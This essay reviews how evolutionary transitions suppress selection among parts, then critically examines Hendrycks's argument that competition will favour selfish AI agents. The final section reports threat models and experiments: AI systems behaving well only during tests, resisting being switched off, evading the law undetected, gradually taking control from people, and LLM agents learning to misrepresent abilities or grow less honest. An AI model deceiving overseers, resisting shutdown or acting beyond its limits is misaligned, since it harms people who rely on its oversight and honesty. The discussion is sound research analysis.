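A species can have some of these mechanisms without others, so biologists who use them to define an organism can disagree about what counts as one. Clarke (2013) compares six such criteria, including bottlenecks, policing and sex, and argues that they identify different individuals. If sex is the test, all the aphids that descend asexually from one fertilized egg are parts of a single organism, like Janzen's scattered dandelions, but each aphid is an organism if the test is a one-celled bottleneck. Clarke adds that the choice of criterion can change a biologist's prediction about whether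 a trait will spread.

### Benefit and alignment

Weak selection among the parts is not enough to produce a complex new individual. Following the philosopher Brett Calcott, Godfrey-Smith also requires that living together generate a benefit and that the parts' reproductive interests align. Interests align when whatever gives one part more descendants also gives the others more. Dennett pointed out that Godfrey-Smith elsewhere criticizes this kind of language about agents. Godfrey-Smith granted the point but still found Calcott's terms helpful.

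In Hamilton's rule, b measures the benefit and r measures one kind of alignment. If the benefit is large but ten random cells found each group, interests align poorly and the cooperators' share falls to 0.457. If one cell founds each group, interests align perfectly, but if b is 0.4 instead of 2, a cooperator's fitness is 0.9 and a cheat's is 1, so the cooperators' share falls to 0.474. The mechanisms of de-Darwinization align the parts' interests, but the benefit has to come from what the parts can do together.

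Real organisms seem to show the same thing. Multicellular life arose several times, but many of the lineages never became very complex, and Godfrey-Smith describes their surviving descendants as thin, weedy filaments in the sea. These lineages may have had aligned interests among their cells but little to gain from becoming more complex.

The benefit also helps to explain why organisms have a soma. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos raise this question in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, because somatic cells are largely excluded from future generations. In a clonal colony of the green alga *Volvox carteri*, some cells specialize in swimming and others in reproduction. If swimming helps the colony enough, the reproductive cells leave more descendants than they would without the swimmers. Bourke holds that in a clone the two kinds of cell do not conflict even over how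 much the organism should invest in survival rather than reproduction.

Even when both requirements hold, the new collective may not adapt well. Watson and colleagues point out that a transition might lock in relationships among the parts that make it harder for the collective to respond to selection. Aligned parts can share a poor design, and improving it still depends on selection among collectives.

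### Cancer and other reversals

A bottleneck keeps variation low at the start of life, but mutation soon restores some of it. Godfrey-Smith quotes an estimate by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that every possible change to a single letter of human DNA occurs in each person's body hundreds of times a day. The estimate is based on about a trillion cell divisions a day and a chance of about one in a billion that any given letter mutates in a division.

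Some mutations weaken the controls on cell division. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (Bertolaso and Dieli, 2017) reviews the standard evolutionary account, in which a cell lineage acquires a series of such mutations, each giving it a growth advantage. Unstable DNA then makes further mutations more likely. V rises as the cells diverge. S rises because a cell's own mutations now affect how many descendants it has in the body, and α rises because cancer cells crowd out others. The cells therefore move back towards the paradigm corner.

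The body has defences against this. Some work inside the cell, such as the checks it must pass before it divides, while others are signals that keep it in its proper tissue. Bertolaso and Dieli note that people get cancer less than once in a lifetime on average, despite having trillions of cells that could become cancerous. Large, long-lived species seem to have additional defences, which helps explain how a body as big as a whale's can control cancer.

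Bertolaso and Dieli doubt that selection among mutant cells explains all of cancer. The gene networks that drive growth also restrain it, so a single cancer-promoting mutation may give a cell no net advantage. Cancer may also spread to other organs without new mutations, because cells can reactivate programmes that embryos use to move cells. Some researchers think cancer starts with a fault in the surrounding tissue. But Bertolaso and Dieli also report evidence that selection favours cancer-promoting mutations even in normal tissue. Renewed selection among cells is therefore probably an important part of cancer, though not the whole explanation.

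The reversal is usually incomplete, because a tumour dies with its host and the next patient's cancer has to start again. A few cancers avoid this by passing between hosts. One venereal tumour of dogs spreads during mating, and its cells have outlived their original host by thousands of years, in effect becoming a parasite with its own line of descent.

Parts can also regain an evolutionary future without any disease. The growing tip of a grapevine has three layers of cells, and only the middle layer produces pollen and ovules. A mutation in the outer layer would normally disappear when the vine died, but growers propagate vines from cuttings, which contain all three layers. Godfrey-Smith describes how a mutation in the outer layer of a Pinot vine produced a smaller plant with grapes that ripen at a different time. Growers have been copying this variety, Pinot meunier, for centuries. An outer-layer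 cell in a French vine is now more closely related to outer-layer cells in New Zealand vines than to the middle-layer cells beside it.

### When design replaces selection

Dennett has used "de-Darwinizing" in two ways. In the 2011 symposium, he extended the biological idea to culture. Godfrey-Smith, citing Kenneth Reisman, had suggested that ideas and customs behave less like a Darwinian population when a society is more structured and power is less equal. Dennett compared this to a multicellular body, in which the organization of the whole restricts the evolution of the parts. The parts of a religion or a scientific theory also depend on one another, so they do not spread or die out as freely as separate songs or words do.

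In the 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett used "de-Darwinization" to describe how foresighted design replaces blind trial and error. In Dennett's account, early culture evolved much as organisms do, through unplanned variations. As people came to understand what they were doing, they increasingly worked out solutions in advance. Dennett compares a termite mound, which no termite plans, with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, which looks similar but began as an architect's plans.

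The two processes can occur separately. A body suppresses selection among its cells without any foresight. An engineer who calculates which bridges would collapse can reject thousands of designs without building them, but this does not make bridges parts of a larger thing that reproduces. Foresight also doesn't necessarily end selection among the things people design. Carmakers plan every model, yet the models differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and manufacturers copy the features that sell. Showing that engineers design cars or AI systems deliberately therefore wouldn't settle whether competition also shapes them.

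## How well the de-Darwinization view fits the evidence

It is hard to test the claim that successful transitions take away most of the parts' capacity to evolve, because the major transitions happened long ago. Nobody can measure how strongly selection acted among the cells of the first animals. But biologists can watch groups of microbes begin to evolve as units in the laboratory, and compare living collectives whose parts have kept different amounts of independence. The view would be in doubt if collectives often became complex, well-adapted units while their parts went on evolving freely.

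### Selecting whole communities of bacteria

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew 60 communities of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in separate wells of a plastic plate. Each community began with equal numbers of red and green cells, which were genetically identical apart from the fluorescent protein they made. An equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours the experimenters chose 30 communities to reproduce, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and put each sample into a fresh well. They discarded the other 30 communities.

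When the experimenters chose communities at random, every community was green after 35 cycles, because green cells grow faster than red ones. Even a small advantage can have this effect. If the ratio of green to red cells rose by 10% in each cycle, an equal mixture would become about 97% green after 35 cycles. When the experimenters instead chose the 30 communities closest to yellow, mixed communities persisted throughout.

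Selection among communities therefore outweighed selection among cells, but the cells were not yet de-Darwinized, because green cells could still outgrow red ones inside each well. The communities stayed mixed only because the experimenters kept discarding the worst half of them. A single-cell bottleneck would not have helped, since a community that starts from one cell is entirely red or entirely green. Partnerships between unlike parts need some other way to keep one partner from displacing the other.

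Rainey expects that continued selection on communities would produce a mechanism that makes new communities resemble their parents more reliably. Suppose only one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent. Then a mutant red cell appears that interacts with green cells in a way that raises the proportion to half. Red and green cells might stick together, for example, or each colour might grow more slowly when it is common. Communities with the mutant would have more offspring that survive the next round, so the mutant would spread. In a model by Doulcier and colleagues, interactions that depend on cell density evolved and corrected chance deviations in the founding mixture. New communities then continued to resemble their parents even without the imposed selection. The experiment shows only the first step, in which selection from outside preserves the mixture.

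### How an environment can make collectives reproduce

The experimenters also carried out the communities' reproduction. In nature, something else has to start the process. Reproduction by a collective is complex, which suggests that it evolved by natural selection among collectives, but collectives can't undergo that kind of selection until they reproduce. Rainey's answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the environment first imposes reproduction on collectives that have no adaptations for it.

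Rainey's example is a pond with scattered reeds. Bacteria grow best at the surface, where there is oxygen, but they need something to hold on to. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat around the reed. Eventually a mat becomes too heavy and sinks, and a cell from a mat on another reed can take its place. The mat that cell came from has then in effect reproduced, and the new mat resembles its parent because it descends from one of the parent's cells.

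Selection then acts on two timescales. Within a mat, the cells that divide fastest become more common. But if fast division makes mats sink early, those cells may found few new mats, while slower cells that put resources into making a sticky polymer keep their mat afloat longer and found more. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar model by Black and colleagues. In that model, one cell colonizes each patch of food, and the surviving cells disperse after a fixed time. Fast growers use up the food early and die off, so a slower strain can have more cells left to disperse. If mutations also allow some cells to stay behind and help the others disperse, a simple soma can evolve.

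The one-cell bottleneck in the pond comes from the spacing of the reeds and the way cells settle on them. It lowers variation within each mat before any mechanism for suppressing competition has evolved. Later, selection among mats may favour cells that can complete the same life cycle without reeds. Some de-Darwinization can therefore occur before any collective-level adaptation, and that adaptation can then produce more.

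### Whether the fitness of parts and collectives can decouple

In another experiment with *Pseudomonas*, Hammerschmidt and colleagues followed mats through a life cycle of this kind. Mats acted as the body, and dispersing cells acted as the germ line, which had to start new mats. They then compared 14 evolved lineages with 15 ancestral ones. The evolved mats were more likely to persist through a generation in competition with an ancestral strain, but contained fewer cells.

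Many biologists would describe this result as fitness decoupling. On this account, which is mainly due to Michod, the fitness of the cells and the collective at first rise and fall together. As the transition proceeds, the collective's fitness increases while the cells' fitness declines, as though the cells had transferred their fitness to the collective.

Bourrat and colleagues argue that no such transfer can happen. The experiment measured the mats' success over a whole generation of mats, but the cells' success only within a mat. The two measures must agree if they cover the same period and the same events.

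For example, suppose one collective produces eight cells, which form two new collectives, while another produces six cells, which form three. The first seems to do better if we count cells, and the second if we count collectives. But if the pattern continues, collectives of the first type will have four cells each and those of the second type will have two.

| Generation | First type: collectives | First type: cells | Second type: collectives | Second type: cells |
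|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 243 | 486 |

The first type doubles each generation and the second triples, whether one counts cells or collectives. The apparent conflict came from comparing total cells after one generation, even though the two types had started with different numbers of cells.

The general proof covers collectives that grow, shrink, die and reproduce at rates that depend on their size. Let cⱼ(t) be the number of collectives in size class j at time t, and kⱼ the number of cells in each. The total number of cells is then

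n(t) = Σ kⱼcⱼ(t)

Under broad conditions the mix of sizes stabilizes, after which every cⱼ grows by the same factor, λ, in each time step. Since n is a weighted sum of the cⱼ, it also grows by this factor. Cells and collectives therefore have the same long-term fitness, ln λ. Their fitnesses could differ only if collectives kept getting larger or smaller forever, which is unrealistic.

Biologists can still measure cell fitness in other ways, by counting how fast cells multiply inside a collective or estimating how the same cells would do if they lived alone. Either number can fall while the collective's fitness rises, but Bourrat and colleagues hold that this fall does not cause the transition. Snowflake yeast, which forms branching clusters because its cells stay attached after dividing, is an example. When researchers selected yeast for sinking quickly, longer cells evolved, because a cluster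 can pack in more of them. Long cells would do worse than round ones outside a cluster, but selection within clusters would still have favoured them if they had done better outside one.

### Tradeoffs between traits

Bourrat and colleagues propose explaining transitions by traits and the tradeoffs between them. In their model, cells divide their resources between growth and the survival of the collective. Cells living alone do best by putting everything into growth, but once they live in collectives, they do better by putting some resources into the collective's survival. Selection therefore shifts the population toward putting more resources into survival and fewer into growth, which makes the cells worse at living alone.

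Rarer mutations may later improve both traits. In a second version of the model, the effects of mutations on growth and survival have a correlation of −0.9, so most mutations that improve one make the other worse. Evolution first moves quickly along the tradeoff and then slowly away from it. Two of the 14 evolved *Pseudomonas* lineages may have reached the slow phase, because their mats persisted better without having fewer cells. These two lineages had evolved a genetic switch that let them change quickly and predictably between the two stages of the life cycle.

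Cyanobacteria also seem to have escaped a tradeoff. Their photosynthesis produces oxygen, which disables the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species photosynthesize during the day and capture nitrogen at night. Filaments of *Anabaena* can do both at once because they contain specialized cells that capture nitrogen and exchange it for carbon products from neighbouring cells. But organisms also escape tradeoffs without forming new collectives, as Bourrat and colleagues acknowledge, so escaping a tradeoff is not enough to identify a transition.

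The objection refutes the idea that parts literally hand over their fitness, but de-Darwinization depends only on *differences* in fitness among the parts, which can disappear while average fitness rises. In the earlier microbe example, founding each group from a single cell removed the differences within groups and raised the cooperators' fitness. The proof in the 2022 paper does not cover such differences, because it assumes that the cells in a population are genetically alike and leaves out cheats. Bourrat and colleagues also accept that counting cells within a collective is the right way to tell which mutants could take over a body, as in cancer.

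The objection weakens some of the evidence for de-Darwinization. The smaller number of cells in the evolved *Pseudomonas* mats does not show that selection among those cells had become weaker. Testing this would require measuring how much the cells in a mat vary and whether the variants leave different numbers of descendants in later mats.

### Cause, result or definition

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether de-Darwinization helps cause a transition, results from it, or is what "transition" means. The last option is attractive because current definitions give very different counts of transitions. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, notes that estimates of how many times multicellular life evolved range from 7 to 25. Some researchers count any cells that stick together, while others require at least eight types of cell.

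Clarke suggests measuring progress through a transition by the share of selection that acts between groups:

between-group selection / (within-group selection + between-group selection)

Both terms are absolute values so that opposite effects don't cancel. For the microbes, the share is 1 if one cell founds each group, 0.75 with two random founders, 0.5 with four and 0.25 with ten. In that example, 0.5 is also the point at which cooperators stop becoming more common.

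Clarke defines individuality by a *capacity* to respond to selection between collectives, rather than by this number. The number can change from one generation to the next through luck, and it can be well above zero when groups have no effect on fitness, as with the herds of deer. Clarke also rejects a definition based on past selection, because it would not help predict what happens next. The capacity must come from mechanisms such as bottlenecks, policing or a separate germ line. In Clarke's view, Godfrey-Smith's account is similar but accepts a narrower list of mechanisms.

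Under this definition, de-Darwinization is only half of a transition. Some of Clarke's mechanisms weaken selection among the parts, while others strengthen selection among the wholes, as sex does by creating new variation. De-Darwinizing the parts is not enough to make the whole Darwinian, as mules show. A mule starts from one cell and has a separate germ line, so its body cells have no more of an evolutionary future than a horse's. But mules almost never have offspring, so selection cannot build adaptations in a population of mules.

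Godfrey-Smith and the biologist Benjamin Kerr treat a transition as a series of stages, each of which calls for a different model. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, summarizes the five stages:

1. Parts begin to interact, but there are no collectives.
2. Collectives form, and parts interact within them.
3. The collectives become more cohesive.
4. The model starts to track collectives, but still measures their success by the number of parts they produce.
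5. The model measures a collective's success by the number of new collectives, without reference to the fitness of the parts.

In the first three stages, descriptions of the parts and of the groups contain the same information, so a biologist can switch between them. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr think the later change of model depends largely on the modeller's interests. Bourrat thinks practical limits force the change. With 100 calculations, one can follow ten separate cells for ten time steps, or two groups of five cells for 50. Tracking every cell in a line of animals over millions of years is impossible, so biologists have to treat the animals as units. Bourrat concludes that the level at which selection acts does not really shift during a transition, although it is useful to speak as if it did.

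This conclusion seems too strong. Bourrat's own example shows that grouping works only when the parts are suitably alike. The average direction of three neighbouring cells is off by at most 20° if they are heading at 200°, 220° and 240°, but by as much as 143° if they are heading at 80°, 240° and 350°. Similarly, ignoring a body's cells gives good predictions only if no lineage of cells is taking over. De-Darwinization helps to explain why a description in terms of bodies works, and whether it has happened does not depend on how much computing power anyone has.

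The evidence suggests that de-Darwinization can both help collectives evolve adaptations and result from selection among them. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, holds that selection between collectives must outweigh selection within them before collectives can evolve adaptations of their own. Early de-Darwinization can make this easier by weakening selection among the parts. Rainey instead describes de-Darwinization as an effect of continued selection among groups. Both are possible in the pond example, because the reeds supply a bottleneck at the start and selection among mats can later strengthen it. But the red and green communities persisted without much de-Darwinization, so it is not the only way for selection among collectives to prevail. It may matter more for keeping a collective together once outside help is gone.

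### Collectives whose parts keep evolving

*A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) offers another way to examine the order of events. It separates whether a collective works as one body from whether it evolves as one unit, two questions that biologists often treat as one. Three of the six types in the classification are collectives.

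| Type | Do the parts work as one body? | Do they evolve as one unit? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | No | No | Hawaiian bobtail squid and its glowing bacteria |
| V | Yes | No | Slug of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* |
| VI | Yes | Yes | Pea aphid and its *Buchnera* bacteria |

Type VI is a completed transition. The aphid passes *Buchnera* to its offspring, and researchers can check whether such partners have stayed together across generations by comparing their family trees. If the trees branch in the same pattern, the partners have evolved as one lineage. Matching trees are good evidence that the bacteria no longer have an evolutionary future apart from their hosts, though they don't show that selection among the bacteria inside one aphid has stopped.

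Type V is the harder case for the de-Darwinization view. The cells of a *Dictyostelium* slug coordinate closely and later build a stalk and spores, but they come together afresh each time, so they remain separate evolutionary lineages. Many animals and plants depend on microbes that each generation picks up from its surroundings. Some bacteria that can't make all the nutrients they need form clusters and feed one another, and the clusters may fall apart when those nutrients become plentiful. Parts can therefore become quite well integrated while still evolving independently.

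Wilmsen and Kost found no example of the reverse, in which parts evolve as one unit but do not yet work as one body. They suggest that physical integration may always come first. If so, integration could begin without de-Darwinization, although it might need it to go further. But a survey of living organisms is weak evidence about the order of past events, because collectives that passed through the missing stage may have left no descendants still in it. The mats on reeds could also be an example of that stage in theory, since each mat descends from a single cell and its cells need not yet divide any labour. Wilmsen and Kost still describe fitness as moving from the parts to the whole, but their classification does not depend on that description.

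Even after a transition is complete, the parts can usually still evolve to some degree, as cells do in cancer. The claim that parts lose their Darwinian status entirely is therefore false of most organisms. Godfrey-Smith's claim that they lose it partially fits the evidence much better.

Okasha discusses a related problem with defining an organism. Queller and the biologist Joan Strassmann define it as the largest unit whose parts cooperate closely with little conflict, which implies that no organism can be part of another. This works for a cell in an animal, but it is awkward for the fungus in a lichen, and more so for a honeybee, which would not be an organism if its colony is one. One could drop the rule that no organism can be part of another, deny that lichens and colonies are full organisms, or treat being an organism as a matter of degree. Okasha prefers the last two options. Treating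 it as a matter of degree fits best with Darwinian space, in which the parts of a honeybee colony can have lost much, but not all, of their independent evolution.

Okasha warns that intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable, so partial cases need not be stages on the way to full de-Darwinization. He also warns that biologists too readily assume that conflict between cooperators and cheats is central to every transition. Microbiologists, for example, have called substances that bacteria release "public goods" without checking whether making them lowers the producer's fitness or helps other cells. If there was little conflict to begin with, suppressing it cannot explain much of the transition.

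Lineages can also return to single-celled life, as Clarke notes several groups of fungi seem to have done. Libby and colleagues have modelled one process that could prevent this. In their model, an organism switches between living as single cells and living in groups, and some mutations help cells in groups but harm them when they live alone. As these mutations build up, cells that return to single life do worse, even when the environment favours it. This ratchet could hold a group together while its cells still compete, so a collective's long survival does not show that its parts have stopped evolving on their own account.

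## The argument that competition will select for selfish AI agents

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection can hold for things that are not alive. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet these conditions and that the results could be catastrophic for people. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. The argument has five steps:

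1. AI systems vary, retain traits from earlier versions and spread at different rates.
2. Competition among firms and states weakens people's deliberate control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The conditions that favour altruism will not hold between AI systems and people.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

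Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that increases a system's own spread, often at the expense of others. A parasite can be selfish in this sense without intending anything, and so can an AI system. In this argument the danger comes from many competing systems that change gradually, whereas the more familiar worry is that flawed training will give one powerful AI the aim of disempowering people.

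### Variation, retention and fitness

Hendrycks expects there to be many AI systems rather than one, because users have different needs. A person might adapt a general model into an assistant, an army might develop systems for defence, and a company might develop them for profit. Developers also have a reason to maintain variety because several different models together tend to give more accurate answers than one alone.

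The retention condition requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can modify an old model, and an AI system can imitate another or design its successor. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits an architecture and datasets. Hendrycks argues that retention does not require reproduction, because the Price equation requires only similarity between successive versions. Web browsers are one of the paper's examples of evolution outside biology. Microsoft ended support for Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which had adopted the underlying technology of its rival, Google's Chrome.

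Selection changes a population only if new systems resemble their own predecessors more than they resemble other systems' predecessors, so similarity between generations is not enough. Suppose two AI products score 2 and 8 for caution, and the product scoring 2 has three successors while the other has one. If developers design all four successors by averaging the two originals, each successor scores 5. The average stays at 5 because the selection term of the Price equation is −1.5 and the transmission term is +1.5. An appendix to Hendrycks's paper avoids this problem with a stricter condition, requiring that the variation itself persist. How well it persists among AI systems is uncertain, since developers copy one another's successful ideas.

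The remaining condition is that systems differ in fitness, which Hendrycks defines as their degree of propagation. Accuracy and low cost should increase fitness, but merely *seeming* useful might too, since users who can't check an answer may reward one that fits what they already believe. Being hard to switch off could also help. If a company depends on one AI system every day but can easily do without another, the first is likely to last longer.

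Hendrycks concludes that selection among AI systems is certain and that only its intensity is in doubt. Its intensity depends on how quickly the systems change, how much they vary and how hard their developers compete. Even intense selection need not favour selfishness, so Hendrycks has to argue for that separately, in the later steps.

### How competition could weaken human control

Hendrycks predicted that people would gradually hand over decisions to AI systems. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Hendrycks's shorter version for *Time* magazine, describes a chief executive whose AI assistant starts by drafting emails and later runs the inbox and spends the company's money. The executive checks its work less as months pass without errors, and companies that restrict their AI systems fall behind. Eventually the executive is in charge mostly in name. Hendrycks called a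 similar story in the original paper speculative and "far from certain".

Governments could face the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines leaders who expect to lose a war unless they give AI weapons more autonomy, which carries a 10% risk of losing control of the weapons. The leaders might take that risk even though it could lead to human extinction.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero instead mastered chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. Developers accepted less transparency for better performance. This is good evidence that competition can erode one safety property, but developers still decided which systems to release. Hendrycks replies that competition constrains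 such decisions so tightly that they amount to natural selection.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly whether competition makes AI systems less honest. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts, and trained each model on the messages that a simulated audience preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most rates of outright falsehood stayed low. Qwen misrepresented products in 0.91% of its pitches before training and 1.43% after one kind of training. Its rate of disinformation on social media rose from 1.66% to 4.79% after another kind.

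Dishonesty did not always explain the models' success. Llama became more successful on social media while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The Qwen model that misrepresented products more often won only 50.08% of its sales contests against the untrained version, so training for approval can make a model less honest even when it barely improves sales.

### "Don't get caught breaking the law"

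Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems with weaker constraints. One company might tell its AI agent "don't break the law", while a less responsible one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent should generally do better because it can obey the law most of the time and break it when that would be profitable and hard to detect.

This reasoning works if everyone else treats the two agents alike. But a visible constraint can make others more willing to cooperate, as Ao and Wu (2026) show in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, pairs of people use AI agents to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they think the other person will. They can't see each other's type,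 but they can see whether the other's AI agent is "moral", meaning it can only cooperate, or unconstrained.

For example, suppose two people each get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population and value mutual cooperation as if it gave them an extra 3. They cooperate only if they see at least a 50% chance that the other person will, so without AI agents everyone defects and gets 1.

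With AI agents, there is an equilibrium in which 70% of conditional cooperators choose the moral AI. Their choice is a visible commitment, so the other conditional cooperators cooperate with them. Conditional cooperators now get 1.31 on average, while selfish people get 2.12 because they exploit users of the moral AI.

Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type becomes more common over time. The conditional cooperators therefore decline, and so does demand for the moral AI. In this example, demand disappears when conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population. People choose the moral AI because of its constraint, but its use then reduces the number of people who want it. Constrained agents therefore lose in the end, as Hendrycks predicted, even though their constraints are not a disadvantage to begin with.

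The result can change if people can refuse to interact. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with users of unconstrained agents, so selfish people gain no advantage. Whether less constrained agents win therefore depends partly on whether others can recognize them and refuse to interact. This lends some support to Hendrycks's example, since an agent instructed not to get caught has a reason to hide that instruction.

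### Whether selection favours selfish behaviour

Hendrycks's main evidence that selection tends to produce selfishness comes from animals. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene for caring for all cubs would spread more slowly than a gene for killing rivals' cubs. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. Altruism is often unstable because selfish individuals can accept help without giving any, as the cheating microbes do.

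Punishment may not remove selfishness either. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it. Aggressive people can restrain themselves when they might be caught, and AI systems could likewise behave well during tests. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness. Deception can therefore explain how selfishness would survive but not how it would arise, so the argument risks being circular.

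The microbes also show that selection can favour altruists if they mostly help one another. The traits it favours among AI agents similarly depend on their environment. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which 20 agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives.

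Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

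| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately, so selection for short answers led to wrong ones. The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them the payment rules or gave them feedback. The result supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can spread harmful traits that nobody intended. But bad service spread only where the market paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, and the same process produced very accurate agents when mistakes were costly.

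Whether agents deceive also seems to depend on what succeeds. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own strategies. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. The experimenters made sure that neither bidder was a perfect match for the client, which gave both a reason to lie.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) found the opposite in a tournament where ten agents chose content to earn karma, the points that posts receive on the forum site Reddit. The agents with the fewest harmful picks finished at the top, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful picks. The agents didn't learn this from punishment, as they made harmful picks 63.3% of the time after a post was removed, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. Copying the winners and discarding the losers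 would still have selected for less harmful agents.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

Selection has also produced altruism, so Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that produced it could make AI systems altruistic towards people. He has more hope for incentives, artificial consciences and institutions than for these mechanisms.

**Reciprocity** can be direct, where individuals help those who are likely to return the favour, or indirect, where helping earns them a reputation that leads others to help them. Hendrycks thinks both could work while people have something to offer, but that once AI systems were far more capable than people, they might gain as little from cooperating with us as we would from cooperating with ravens. A difference in ability does not by itself prevent exchange, however. *Evolution of Cooperation* includes plants and their pollinators among its examples,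 and a bee can do far more than a flower but still needs its nectar. AI systems still need people to supply hardware and money and to put them to use, so Hendrycks's argument is a prediction about a time when they no longer do.

Kin selection favours helping relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, it does so when the ratio of cost to benefit is less than relatedness, but Hendrycks mistakenly writes that the ratio must be greater. Even with the rule corrected, kin selection would not protect people, because people and AI systems are not related in the relevant sense.

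Hendrycks also predicts that kin selection would make AI systems favour one another, since they resemble each other more than they resemble people, but this doesn't follow. In Hamilton's theory, relatives have an "above-average probability" of sharing genes (*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*). If all competing AI systems were equally similar to one another, none would be more closely related than average. Kin selection could lead copies of one system to help each other against rival systems, but that is different from AI systems uniting against people.

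Group selection favours groups whose members help one another. Hendrycks argues that groups consisting only of AI systems would outcompete mixed groups unless the people in them added value. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes a similar argument using two hypothetical states run by AI systems, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state focuses on satisfying its people, while the other invests more in resources and technology. The second grows stronger, and might conquer the first and eventually dispense with its own people. A single conquest would be enough to cause a disaster, even though two states are too few for selection to build complex adaptations.

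Moral reasoning might lead intelligent systems to treat people well. Hendrycks argues that this would make people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems act on them. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be about 51%. Hendrycks suggests that a utilitarian AI might replace people with digital minds that produce more pleasure, and that a Kantian AI might refuse to kill or lie but take little interest in human well-being. These examples show that moral reasoning doesn't guarantee safety, but not that it is unlikely to help.

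Hendrycks doesn't discuss another mechanism, network reciprocity, in which clusters of cooperators outperform defectors. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* lists it as one of the five main mechanisms for cooperation, along with direct and indirect reciprocity, kin selection and group selection. People and firms might form clusters with AI systems that treat them well, and refuse to deal with others, as in one of Ao and Wu's equilibria. AI-only clusters would still replace these if people had nothing to offer.

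### Fitness convergence

Hendrycks also predicts what he calls fitness convergence among AI systems that can edit their own values. Some might change themselves to value their own fitness directly. Others might value beauty, pleasure or human welfare, and would sometimes give up a chance to spread for their sake. If the first kind kept outcompeting the second, fitness would become the main goal of the surviving systems.

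Fitness convergence resembles instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. But fitness convergence concerns the goals that would remain after many rounds of competition, while instrumental convergence requires no competition because it is about the means a single agent would choose.

However, selection favours behaviour that spreads, whether or not the organism values spreading. Evolution gave people a strong appetite for sugar and fat, as Hendrycks points out, but it did not make leaving descendants everyone's main goal. An AI system that cared only about solving its users' problems could spread widely without valuing its own fitness.

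An appetite for sugar becomes harmful when food is plentiful, whereas a system that valued fitness directly could adjust its behaviour to new conditions. That would be an advantage in a fast-changing environment, but such a system might also lose customers and partners who recognized its goal. Hendrycks notes elsewhere in the paper that taking a goal such as the pursuit of power to extremes can reduce fitness. Fitness convergence therefore seems possible under intense and lasting competition, but far from inevitable.

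### What counts as selfish

Even if every step so far were right, the conclusion would depend on what "selfish" means. The paper defines the word by behaviour, but its introduction says that selfish systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", a claim about motives that doesn't follow from the definition.

Boudry and Friederich compare this with talk of selfish genes. One could say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by making the dogs cute, but this does not make spaniels selfish. Boudry and Friederich suggest that an advanced AI would be selfish in something like the ordinary sense if its own survival were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

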